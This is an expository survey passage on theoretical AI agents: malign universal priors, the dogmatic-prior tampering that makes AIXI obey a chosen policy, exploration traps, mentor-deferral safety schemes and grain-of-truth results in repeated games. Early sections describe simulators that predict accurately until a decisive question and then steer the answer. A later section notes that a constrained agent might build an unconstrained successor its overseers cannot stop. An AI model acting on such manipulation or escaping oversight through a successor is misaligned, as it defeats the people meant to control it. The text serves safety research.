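One could instead give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, which is close to Matolcsi's advice about stakes. But someone must then specify what counts as important before the predictor has learned much about the universe. If this measure of importance overestimates the value of some region of space, aliens can increase the weight of their zoo planets by giving them access to that region. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance.

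### Limiting computation

A speed prior penalizes long computations as well as long programs. In the version Xu describes, a program loses one bit of weight each time its running time doubles. If the simulators' program has a 10-bit lead over the true hypothesis, it loses that lead when it takes more than about 1,000 times as long to run, and evolving a civilization that then simulates other universes might take far longer.

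However, Taylor doubts that the program needs to simulate the civilization. A program that reasoned abstractly about whether the Earth is likely to be in a zoo and what the zookeepers would want might be both short and fast. A commenter asks how such a program could know what the aliens would do without simulating them, and Taylor's post doesn't settle this. Xu adds an argument from Evan Hubinger that a fast program may contain slower parts. For example, a quick way to classify images is to search for a suitable neural network and then use it, but requiring the network to be as fast as possible could slow the search.

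A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that a strict speed limit would also usually exclude the true hypothesis, because simulating our universe takes an enormous amount of computation. The predictor would then have to rely on faster approximations, and one of these might be a general learning method with its own goals.

Another commenter proposes allowing only programs below a fixed length and running time. The usual regret bound then holds against every permitted program. This is useful for ordinary forecasting, but a program could still predict accurately until the decisive question and then answer it wrongly.

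### Making the decision harder to target

Xu suggests using precise historical data to choose the universal machine. Simulators would then struggle to predict which version of the prior people will use, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by targeting a favourable one. This defence assumes that simulators can't easily reproduce the history and can't cooperate with simulators favoured by other versions.

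People could also refuse to act when plausible hypotheses disagree. A commenter on Taylor's post combines this idea with a shorter description of the truth. Hypotheses could refer to the predictor's own source code in only a few bits, so "the place where this code runs" becomes a short way to locate the data. This should bring the true hypothesis's probability close to that of the simulators' hypotheses. A system learning what a person wants would then rely only on periods for which the remaining hypotheses agree about the person's behaviour.

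The threshold for disagreement is hard to set. In the example with a 10-bit lead, the true hypothesis has a probability of only 0.1 per cent, so a rule that ignores hypotheses below 1 per cent would ignore it. Kosoy argues more generally that a system that stops at every small disagreement will always stop, while one that tolerates them may follow the simulators.

### How many good predictors are dangerous

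In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how many of the approximate predictors with a given training loss would be dangerous. Their proposed system learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. It distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it treats what people say as evidence and doesn't learn to imitate their goals. Training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its forecasts, and a guardrail withholds any forecast whose estimated risk of harm is too high.

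Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold. They group predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

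They argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors, or a few very large ones. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the risk whenever a step in the harmful plan came up, and few predictors would do this by chance. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences. Any increase would have to come from an accidental link between dangerousness and features that training rewards.

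This argument addresses dangerous agents that might arise while a predictor still only approximates the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues include predictors that explain their data through a hidden strategic actor, such as one of Christiano's simulators. But they measure errors and harm relative to the exact posterior, and they assume that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched that posterior. They leave open the possibility that someone has engineered the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm.

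Christiano's argument concerns the exact posterior. If simulators dominated that posterior, a predictor that matched it perfectly would have the lowest possible training loss and would still output the simulators' answer. The guardrail relies on the same predictor's estimates of harm, so it might fail to block that answer.

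## An agent whose prior threatens disaster for exploring

A pure predictor observes the next bit regardless of its forecast, so a false belief adds some log loss and then fades. An agent that chooses actions observes only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes an action leads to disaster, it avoids that action and never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. An opponent who can tamper with the agent's prior can therefore cause a loss that keeps growing, even when the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses.

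### AIXI

In each round the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy maps everything that has happened so far to the next action. Each hypothesis is now an environment that reacts to the agent, assigning probabilities to the next observation and reward given the actions so far.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's approach to this setting. It mixes all the environments a universal machine can generate, giving simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward under this mixture ξ. It discounts later rewards so that their sum stays finite. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every round gives a value of 1.

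AIXI is optimal in the limited sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though another may do better in any particular environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may not.

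### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use this gap to make AIXI obey almost any policy:

1. Choose a computable policy π and a small number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent's actions match π. From the first deviation on, ν pays a reward of 0 for ever.
3. Replace ξ with the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The new mixture still gives every environment positive weight, so it is as universal as the old one. While the agent obeys π, everything it sees has the same probability under ν as under ξ, so the posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). An agent that deviates earns no reward if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). Obeying is therefore the only optimal action as long as the agent expects more than ε from π.

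Suppose the left of two levers pays 0.1 in every round and the right one pays 1. The opponent picks the policy "always pull left" and sets ε to 0.05, so ν has posterior weight 95 per cent and the right lever has an expected value of at most 0.048. If the agent's estimate for the left lever starts above 0.05 and settles at the true value of 0.1, the agent never pulls the right lever. Over 1,000 rounds it earns 900 less than it would have by always pulling right. A single pull of the right lever would have refuted ν, because ν assigns zero probability to a reward of 1 after a deviation.

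The same tampering would add at most log₂ 40 (about 5.3) bits to a predictor's total log loss, because it divides each original weight by at most 40.

A dogmatic prior can harm an agent even in a prediction task if the agent earns rewards for its guesses and plans ahead. Leike and Hutter consider a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit and a policy that gets only every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the current round avoids this problem, because once it has learned that the policy's next guess will be wrong, it has no reward to lose by guessing differently.

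Dogmatic priors also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter score a policy by its expected reward under a universal prior, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different universal prior. If the measure itself uses a dogmatic prior, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

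### Indifference and Pareto optimality

A second construction, the indifference prior, removes the agent's preferences. It applies to an agent that cares only about the first m rounds. With two possible actions, the new universal machine treats the first m bits of each program as a key. If the k-th bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions in round k before passing the choice to the simulated environment, and if the bit is 0, it passes the choice unchanged.

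Each environment now has an equally weighted twin with the current round's actions swapped, and the earlier rounds don't reveal which twin is real. All policies have the same expected reward, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This construction is less alarming than the dogmatic prior because it lengthens every program by m bits. For a lifetime of 1,000 rounds, a predictor using that machine would also have no useful regret bound until the game was over.

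Pareto optimality is a standard for judging agents that doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the standard can't be used there to distinguish good agents from bad ones.

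Suppose another policy does better than π in some environment. Then the two policies choose different actions after some history. Another environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the next action is π's and 0 forever if it isn't. The other policy does worse than π there. A program for this environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that always pulls the left lever.

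### Giving up on exploration without an opponent

An agent with an ordinary-looking prior can also stop exploring too soon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always pays 1/2. The risky action pays 0 before some unknown round i and 1 from then on. The prior gives probability 1/2 to the risky action never paying, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to it starting to pay in round i, counting from 0. Each round's reward counts 90 per cent as much as the previous round's.

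In round 0, trying the risky action once and sticking with it if it pays has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever pay is then 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts paying in round 101, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

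By the agent's own beliefs, this is the right decision. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

### Traps

An agent cannot guarantee low regret if an action has irreversible effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

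Let the two rewards be 1 and 0. Whatever probabilities the agent uses for its first choice, it picks the bad action with probability at least 1/2 in at least one version of the problem. In that version, its expected regret against the best policy is at least T/2 after T rounds. So no agent, Bayesian or otherwise, can have sublinear regret in every environment.

Hedge avoids this difficulty because its regret compares the predictor with experts on the data that actually occurred. This regret does not account for the data the opponent would have produced if the predictor had followed a particular expert from the start, which is often what matters for an agent.

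Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard for agents. It requires the value of the agent's policy to approach the best value still achievable from its current position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal. AIXI can fail even this test, as the lever example shows. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a stronger result by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. For any margin below 1/4 and any deterministic policy, there is a computable environment where the policy's value does not eventually stay within that margin of the best value.

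### Thompson sampling

Randomizing can restore asymptotic optimality, as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, works as follows in this setting:

1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until nearly all of the discounted reward, counted from the time of the draw, is in the past.
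3. Update the posterior and draw again.

If the true environment belongs to a countable class and has positive prior weight, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero. The posterior weight of the true environment does not vanish, so the agent keeps drawing it and acting on it. When the agent draws a false environment that predicts more reward than the agent would actually receive, acting on that prediction reveals the error.

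In the lever example, most draws produce the dogmatic environment ν, and the agent pulls left. But if the environments that favour the right lever have a combined posterior weight of 1 per cent, the agent tries that lever after 100 draws on average, and the reward refutes ν. Under a simplicity prior, the only such environment might have a posterior weight of 2^−20. The agent would then need about a million draws on average, and each extra bit in that environment's description would double the wait.

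The guarantee applies to the average gap. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the agent never stops making excursions that lose reward, though they become rarer, so the gap itself never settles at zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) makes the gap itself converge to zero with probability 1, for agents with a bounded planning horizon, by having them explore more when they expect to learn more.

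For Thompson sampling to have sublinear regret, the environment must be recoverable. In a recoverable environment, an agent that follows the worst possible policy and then switches to the best one eventually loses almost nothing by its late start. The agent's discount function must also meet mild conditions.

Exploration can be wasteful even without traps. Suppose a slot machine has one arm that always pays 0.99 and 1,000 others, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, the Bayes-optimal policy keeps to the first arm and has a regret of 10. Thompson sampling looks for the best arm, and Leike and colleagues calculate that its regret is about 500.

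### The danger of trying everything

In a dangerous environment, an agent risks much more by pursuing asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that achieves it with probability 1 in every computable environment must try everything, again and again. Suppose the agent stopped trying some course of action after a hundred attempts. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt is not asymptotically optimal there. The possibility of such a reward forces the agent to keep exploring, whereas an agent with the dogmatic prior avoids exploring because it expects disaster.

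If an agent keeps attempting something that carries at least a fixed chance of destroying it each time, one of the attempts eventually will. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the probability of surviving 5,000 attempts is 0.7 per cent. The agent avoids this only if it loses the ability to make such attempts, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer close to the maximum reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling explores in this way whether or not that assumption holds.

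### Choosing a better prior, or exploring anyway

An obvious objection to Leike and Hutter is that nobody would choose a machine with a dogmatic prior built in. They consider requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine can simulate the reference machine with a program of only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or roughly five in the lever example. For the reference machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the program has to specify π and ε, so a length limit would rule out threats that enforce complicated policies. The limit would do little against a threat that enforces "always pull left", and the requirement leaves open which reference machine to use.

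In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, and proved that no such distribution exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial criterion, which is that a class of machines cannot be especially suitable for induction if it allows arbitrary weights on environments.

Restricting the environments, where possible, works better than restricting the machine. Leike and Hutter note that the Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in one class of environments, where the agent can always get from any state to any other and its planning horizon grows without limit. No hypothesis in such a class can include permanent punishment. The real world falls outside this class because some harm is irreversible.

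Another option is to force exploration. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts the future reward of each action directly, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but picks one at random with a fixed probability. If its prior gives positive weight to the correct reward predictions, then for any margin above zero, suitable settings eventually bring its value within that margin of the best achievable and keep it there. If it picked at random in 1 per cent of rounds, it would try the right lever within about 200 rounds on average, whether or not that lever was fatal.

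### Deferring to a mentor

An agent that can't learn safely by trial and error may be able to learn from someone who already knows what is safe. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states and assume that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Regret is now the gap between the agent's reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so it includes everything the agent loses by falling into a trap the mentor would have avoided. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even if some actions are irreversible. The bound on regret weakens quickly as states take more numbers to describe. With ten numbers, regret may grow as the 0.95th power of the number of rounds.

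Bayesian versions use the posterior to decide when to ask the mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects its most probable hypotheses until they cover, for example, 95 per cent of the posterior, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them, as if an opponent would pick the environment from that set. This pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent hands control to the mentor when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks.

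Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, turn the fear of disaster into a safety device. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from novelty and a great deal to lose. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy with two exceptions:

1. At random times, which become rarer, it lets a mentor act for a number of rounds.
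2. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, it lets a mentor act until its confidence returns.

The second rule takes effect in situations that a short program can identify as new. The universal prior gives such programs appreciable weight, and some of them predict a reward of −L from then on. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that depends on the machine, the Bayes-optimal policy never causes an event that takes K bits to define unless a mentor has caused it first. The agent therefore won't cause a catastrophe that has a short definition if its mentors never do.

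The performance guarantees depend on w, the prior weight of the true environment. With a discount factor of γ, the expected number of rounds in which the second rule applies is at most

(L/(1 − γ)) ln(1/w).

If the environment takes 100 bits to specify, L is 1,000 and γ is 0.99, the limit is about 6.9 million rounds. The tampering in the lever example would divide w by 40, which would raise this limit by only about 5 per cent, so a dogmatic prior can no longer make the agent do worse than the mentor without limit. But the agent may still never pull the right lever if the mentor never does.

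A second bound limits the sum, over T rounds, of the agent's squared shortfall in value relative to a mentor. Its main term grows as L²T^(2/3) ln(1/w). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed T anyway, and the bound is informative only when it is below T. With a single mentor and the numbers above, that takes about 2 × 10^25 rounds, although the agent may do far better than the bound guarantees.

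Raising L to cover more complicated catastrophes makes this worse. Each extra bit in the definition of the event doubles the L needed, which doubles the limit on safety interventions and quadruples the main term of the second bound. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty, so it may never achieve results beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

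## Two learners who try to predict each other

An agent's environment may contain a second agent that is learning about the first at the same time. The simplest example is matching pennies, the game that Shannon's machine played. In each round, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ.

Suppose the matcher is a Bayesian that believes the mismatcher is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias θ towards heads. With a uniform prior over θ, its forecasts follow Laplace's rule. Its best response is to choose the side it considers more likely, and it chooses heads if tied. A mismatcher that can compute this choice does the opposite and wins every round.

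| Round | Matcher's belief about θ (density proportional to) | Forecast of heads | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | 1 − θ | 1/3 | Tails | Heads |
| 3 | θ(1 − θ) | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |
| 4 | θ(1 − θ)² | 2/5 | Tails | Heads |
| 5 | θ²(1 − θ)² | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |
| 6 | θ²(1 − θ)³ | 3/7 | Tails | Heads |

After 100 rounds, the posterior for θ has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The matcher has lost every round, yet it is confident that the coin is nearly fair and expects to win about half of the remaining rounds. It can't learn from its losses because no hypothesis in its class connects the mismatcher's choices with its own.

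Two Bayesians of this kind also mislead each other. If the mismatcher makes the same assumption about the matcher, and also chooses heads when indifferent, the matcher wins the first round, the mismatcher the next two, the matcher the next three, and so on. In this process, which game theorists call fictitious play, each player chooses heads half the time in the long run, so both become certain that they face a fair coin. Yet both repeat the same choice for longer and longer stretches, which the hypothesis "the same as last time" would predict almost perfectly.

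### A grain of truth

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each side with probability 1/2.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players approach an equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. The result also requires that the players repeat one game forever, see all of each other's moves, know their own payoffs, and choose best responses to their beliefs (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*). Under these conditions, for any margin ε, with probability 1 the players from some time on play almost as they would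 in an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain the steps behind this result:

1. By dominance, each player's beliefs give every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that the player's forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities.
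2. Each player is therefore choosing a best response to beliefs that are nearly correct about what will happen.
3. A player may still be wrong about how the others would react to moves it never makes. But in a repeated game with visible moves, some equilibrium leads to almost the same play.

The fixed-coin Bayesians have no grain of truth, because neither opponent is a coin.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where the condition holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. The class contains one strategy for each round t, which cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. It also contains the strategy that defects only after the opponent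 has defected. A Bayesian with any prior over this class cooperates until an imminent defection seems likely enough, then defects forever. This behaviour is in the class, so two such Bayesians approach an equilibrium.

The class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Because tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after its opponent does, the best response may now be to defect and later return to cooperation. No strategy in the class does this, since tit-for-tat never defects first and the others never cooperate again after defecting.

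### Why best responses fall outside the class

John Nachbar showed in papers from 1997 and 2005 that this problem is hard to avoid. Wyeth and colleagues summarize the result as four requirements that no class of strategies can meet together in games like matching pennies:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
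- For every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Suppose the matcher's best response is deterministic and belongs to the class. Swapping its two moves gives a strategy with which the mismatcher wins every round. This strategy is also in the class, so the matcher learns to predict it. But a matcher who can predict the mismatcher and responds well should win nearly every round, which contradicts the mismatcher winning every round. The third requirement extends the argument to randomized responses.

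The class of all computable strategies has the same problem. By Putnam's argument, no best response to a prior over this class can be computable. If one were, the class would include a program that always makes the opposing move.

AIXI illustrates the same difficulty. A program can approximate each of AIXI's hypotheses from below, but it cannot do this for AIXI's own behaviour. When two AIXI agents interact, each is therefore outside the other's hypothesis class, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

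Adding the missing strategy to the class doesn't help. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, if player 2's hypotheses expand to include player 1's best response, player 2's best response may change. Player 1 must then add that strategy to its hypotheses, which may change player 1's best response again. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the best responses to priors over it.

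### Reflective oracles

Two programs can't predict each other by simulation, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a specified kind of question, even if no program could. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle themselves.

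A question to the oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom to randomize prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes or no with equal probability, which makes the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly 1/2.

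A program that runs forever outputs neither 0 nor 1. In that case the oracle assigns the missing probability to the two outputs, so each program with access to the oracle defines a complete set of forecasts.

Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one such oracle in the limit. It searches for consistent answers as follows:

1. Choose tentative probabilities of yes for the first k questions, in multiples of 2^−k.
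2. Run the programs in those questions for k steps to check the answers for contradictions.
3. If there are none, refine the answers and add another question. If no consistent extension exists, go back and change an earlier answer.

There are only finitely many options at each stage, so the answers eventually converge, though the program can't tell how close they are.

The class now consists of every environment that some program with the oracle can generate, including all computable ones. A Bayesian mixture over this class is also in the class. So is a best response to it, even though a program can only estimate the values of the two moves and may be unable to tell whether they are equal. The player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

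(value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the player chooses heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomize, and either choice is a best response.

### Players who share an oracle

The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesians with this class. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, point out that it neither constructed the necessary class of strategies nor proved the claim, and their 2025 paper does both. They construct a strategy in the class that dominates every strategy in it, and each player uses this strategy as its belief about each opponent. If all players choose best responses with the help of the same oracle, their play in any computable repeated game approaches an ε-equilibrium for every ε.

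In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each side with probability close to 1/2. This is surprising because a Bayesian never needs to randomize. It happens because both sides become equally good and the oracle breaks the tie.

Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class does not meet its requirement about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round t, consults the oracle about the t-th program on a list and does the opposite of what it indicates. This strategy differs from each deterministic program at least once, so no deterministic strategy in the class can match it in every round.

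Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another difficulty in 2001. If each payoff changes by a small random real number, the probability that the two sides of the penny have exactly equal value is zero. Rational players then don't randomize, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class allows only countably many games, which excludes arbitrary real-valued changes. They add that the oracle's treatment of programs that never finish can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

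This reply defends the theorem but also shows how much of the coordination comes from the oracle rather than the players' own reasoning. Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming all players use the same oracle is hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. Kosoy and Pathak think finding a general and natural class is still an open problem.

Knowing the game also matters. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesians play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always chooses heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds. Each could win every round by changing strategy. Both have a grain of truth, but dogmatic priors like those in the previous section keep them from deviating, so they never learn.

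Thompson sampling avoids this problem. If every player uses it with this class, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. This holds in any computable game, even if the players don't initially know that anyone else is playing.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues go further by having agents predict their own actions as well. Each hypothesis is now a universe that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. An agent's own choice then becomes evidence about other agents that may resemble it.

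In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, suppose an agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability c. The expected payoff is then 3c for cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) for defecting, so the agent cooperates if c is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Under classical game theory, a player should defect even against an exact copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues treat an agent's choice as evidence of its opponent's, partly because current AI models that predict both actions and observations also estimate conditional probabilities.

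A simplicity prior encourages such reasoning. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two copies of that agent needs little more than 1,000 bits to specify both, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that length needs about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

The paper gives these agents a grain of truth by using either a reflective oracle or a new construction called the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a universal mixture over programs that can consult an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts. The paper proves that the inductor exists and that, in any universe in its class, its forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor doesn't reassign the probability of programs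 that never finish. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only approximately and a finite number of steps ahead.

Agents with a reflective oracle and unlimited planning approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Agents with the new inductor also approach it if they plan further ahead and more accurately over time. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, and its observations agree with those beliefs. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because an agent can remain wrong about actions it never takes.

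A badly chosen universal machine can prevent even this for agents that always plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Such an agent plans its next k actions and assumes that afterwards it will behave as its model of itself predicts. In the counterexample, the action "up" gives a steady reward. Switching to "down" gives no reward for k rounds, then a reward of 1 per round for as long as the agent keeps choosing it.

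Suppose k is 1, "up" gives a reward of 0.85, and each round's reward counts 90 per cent as much as the previous round's. On a scale where a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1, persisting with "down" is worth 0.9 and staying with "up" is worth 0.85. But the agent expects to go back to "up" after one "down", so it values trying "down" at 0.81 at most. It therefore chooses "up" forever, and each choice confirms its model of itself.

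The universal machine causes this by giving the shortest codes to programs that combine the true environment with the policy "always up". Ten such programs, with codes of 1 to 10 bits, receive 99.9 per cent of the prior. The agent is therefore almost certain of the true environment from the start, but it fails because of a prediction about its own behaviour that it never tests.

The result also applies to Self-AIXI, an agent proposed in 2023 that plans one step ahead in this way. This refutes its designers' conjecture that only exotic hypothesis classes would cause such a failure. The result does not apply to agents whose planning horizon is unlimited or keeps growing.

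### Playing without a model of the opponent

A no-regret player doesn't need a grain of truth. In matching pennies, the earlier regret bound guarantees that Hedge with two fixed choices wins at least 481 of 1,000 rounds on average, as long as the mismatcher can't see its random draws in advance, whereas the fixed-coin Bayesian could lose all 1,000.

As the number of rounds grows, the guaranteed share of wins approaches 1/2, the value of the game, which is the highest average any player can guarantee. If both players use Hedge, neither can do much better than 1/2. Over 1,000 rounds, each player chooses their more frequent side at most 537 times on average, so the frequencies are close to those of the Nash equilibrium.

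In general games, no-regret play leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over the players' joint moves under which no player would gain, on average, by committing to one fixed move while the others' moves stay the same. If every player has low regret per round, no fixed move would have earned any of them much more against the moves the others actually made, so the frequencies of their joint moves approximate such an equilibrium.

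The no-regret standard allows very poor play. Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors both cycle through the moves in that order. They tie every round. A player who switched to any fixed move would win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie the rest, so neither has any regret. But either could win every round by noticing the pattern, and a Bayesian whose prior gave the pattern reasonable weight would soon do so.

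Regret also doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores at least 1 point more than cooperating against the same move by the opponent. A no-regret player must therefore defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who always defects scores 1,004 points and has no regret, because cooperating would have scored less against the moves the opponent made. A player who always cooperates scores 3,000 but has a regret of 2,000, because defecting would have scored 5,000 if the opponent had kept cooperating. A Bayesian who gives this opponent enough prior weight can predict the retaliation and will cooperate.

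## A prior over the opponent's strategies

Unlike a no-regret player, a Bayesian needs beliefs about its opponent to choose a move. But if those beliefs are as pessimistic as possible, both players have the same regret.

Suppose the opponent must announce a probability distribution over complete sequences before the game, then draw its moves from it. A predictor who knows the distribution can minimize its expected loss in every round. Its expected regret against the best expert in hindsight is the Bayesian regret for that distribution. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* that the highest Bayesian regret any distribution can force equals the lowest worst-case regret any predictor can guarantee against an opponent who reacts to every forecast, even though that opponent looks much harder to face. A distribution that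 forces the highest Bayesian regret is called a least favourable prior.

The proof works backwards from the last round:

1. In the last round, the predictor commits to a forecast and the opponent picks the worst bit for it. Letting the opponent pick a distribution over bits changes nothing, because the best distribution puts all its weight on the worst bit.
2. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of these two choices doesn't matter, so the opponent can announce its distribution first.
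3. This gives the value of the last round after every possible history. The same steps then apply to the round before, and so on back to the first.

The distributions announced after each history combine into a single distribution over sequences. The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, continuous and convex in the prediction, and that the possible predictions form a compact convex set, such as the probabilities from 0 to 1. Guesses of 0 or 1 qualify if the predictor randomizes, because the expected loss is then linear in the probability of guessing 1.

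### Two experts and a fair coin

If the experts are again "always 0" and "always 1" and the opponent tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, every predictor makes 500 errors on average. But the number of ones differs from 500 by about 12.6 on average, so the better expert averages about 487.4 errors. Every predictor therefore has an expected regret of about 12.6, and at least that much regret on some sequence.

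No other distribution forces more regret. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the minimax regret in this game approaches √(n/2π) for n rounds (recounted in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 1998, *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*). Hedge's guarantee of 18.6 is thus only six errors above the best possible.

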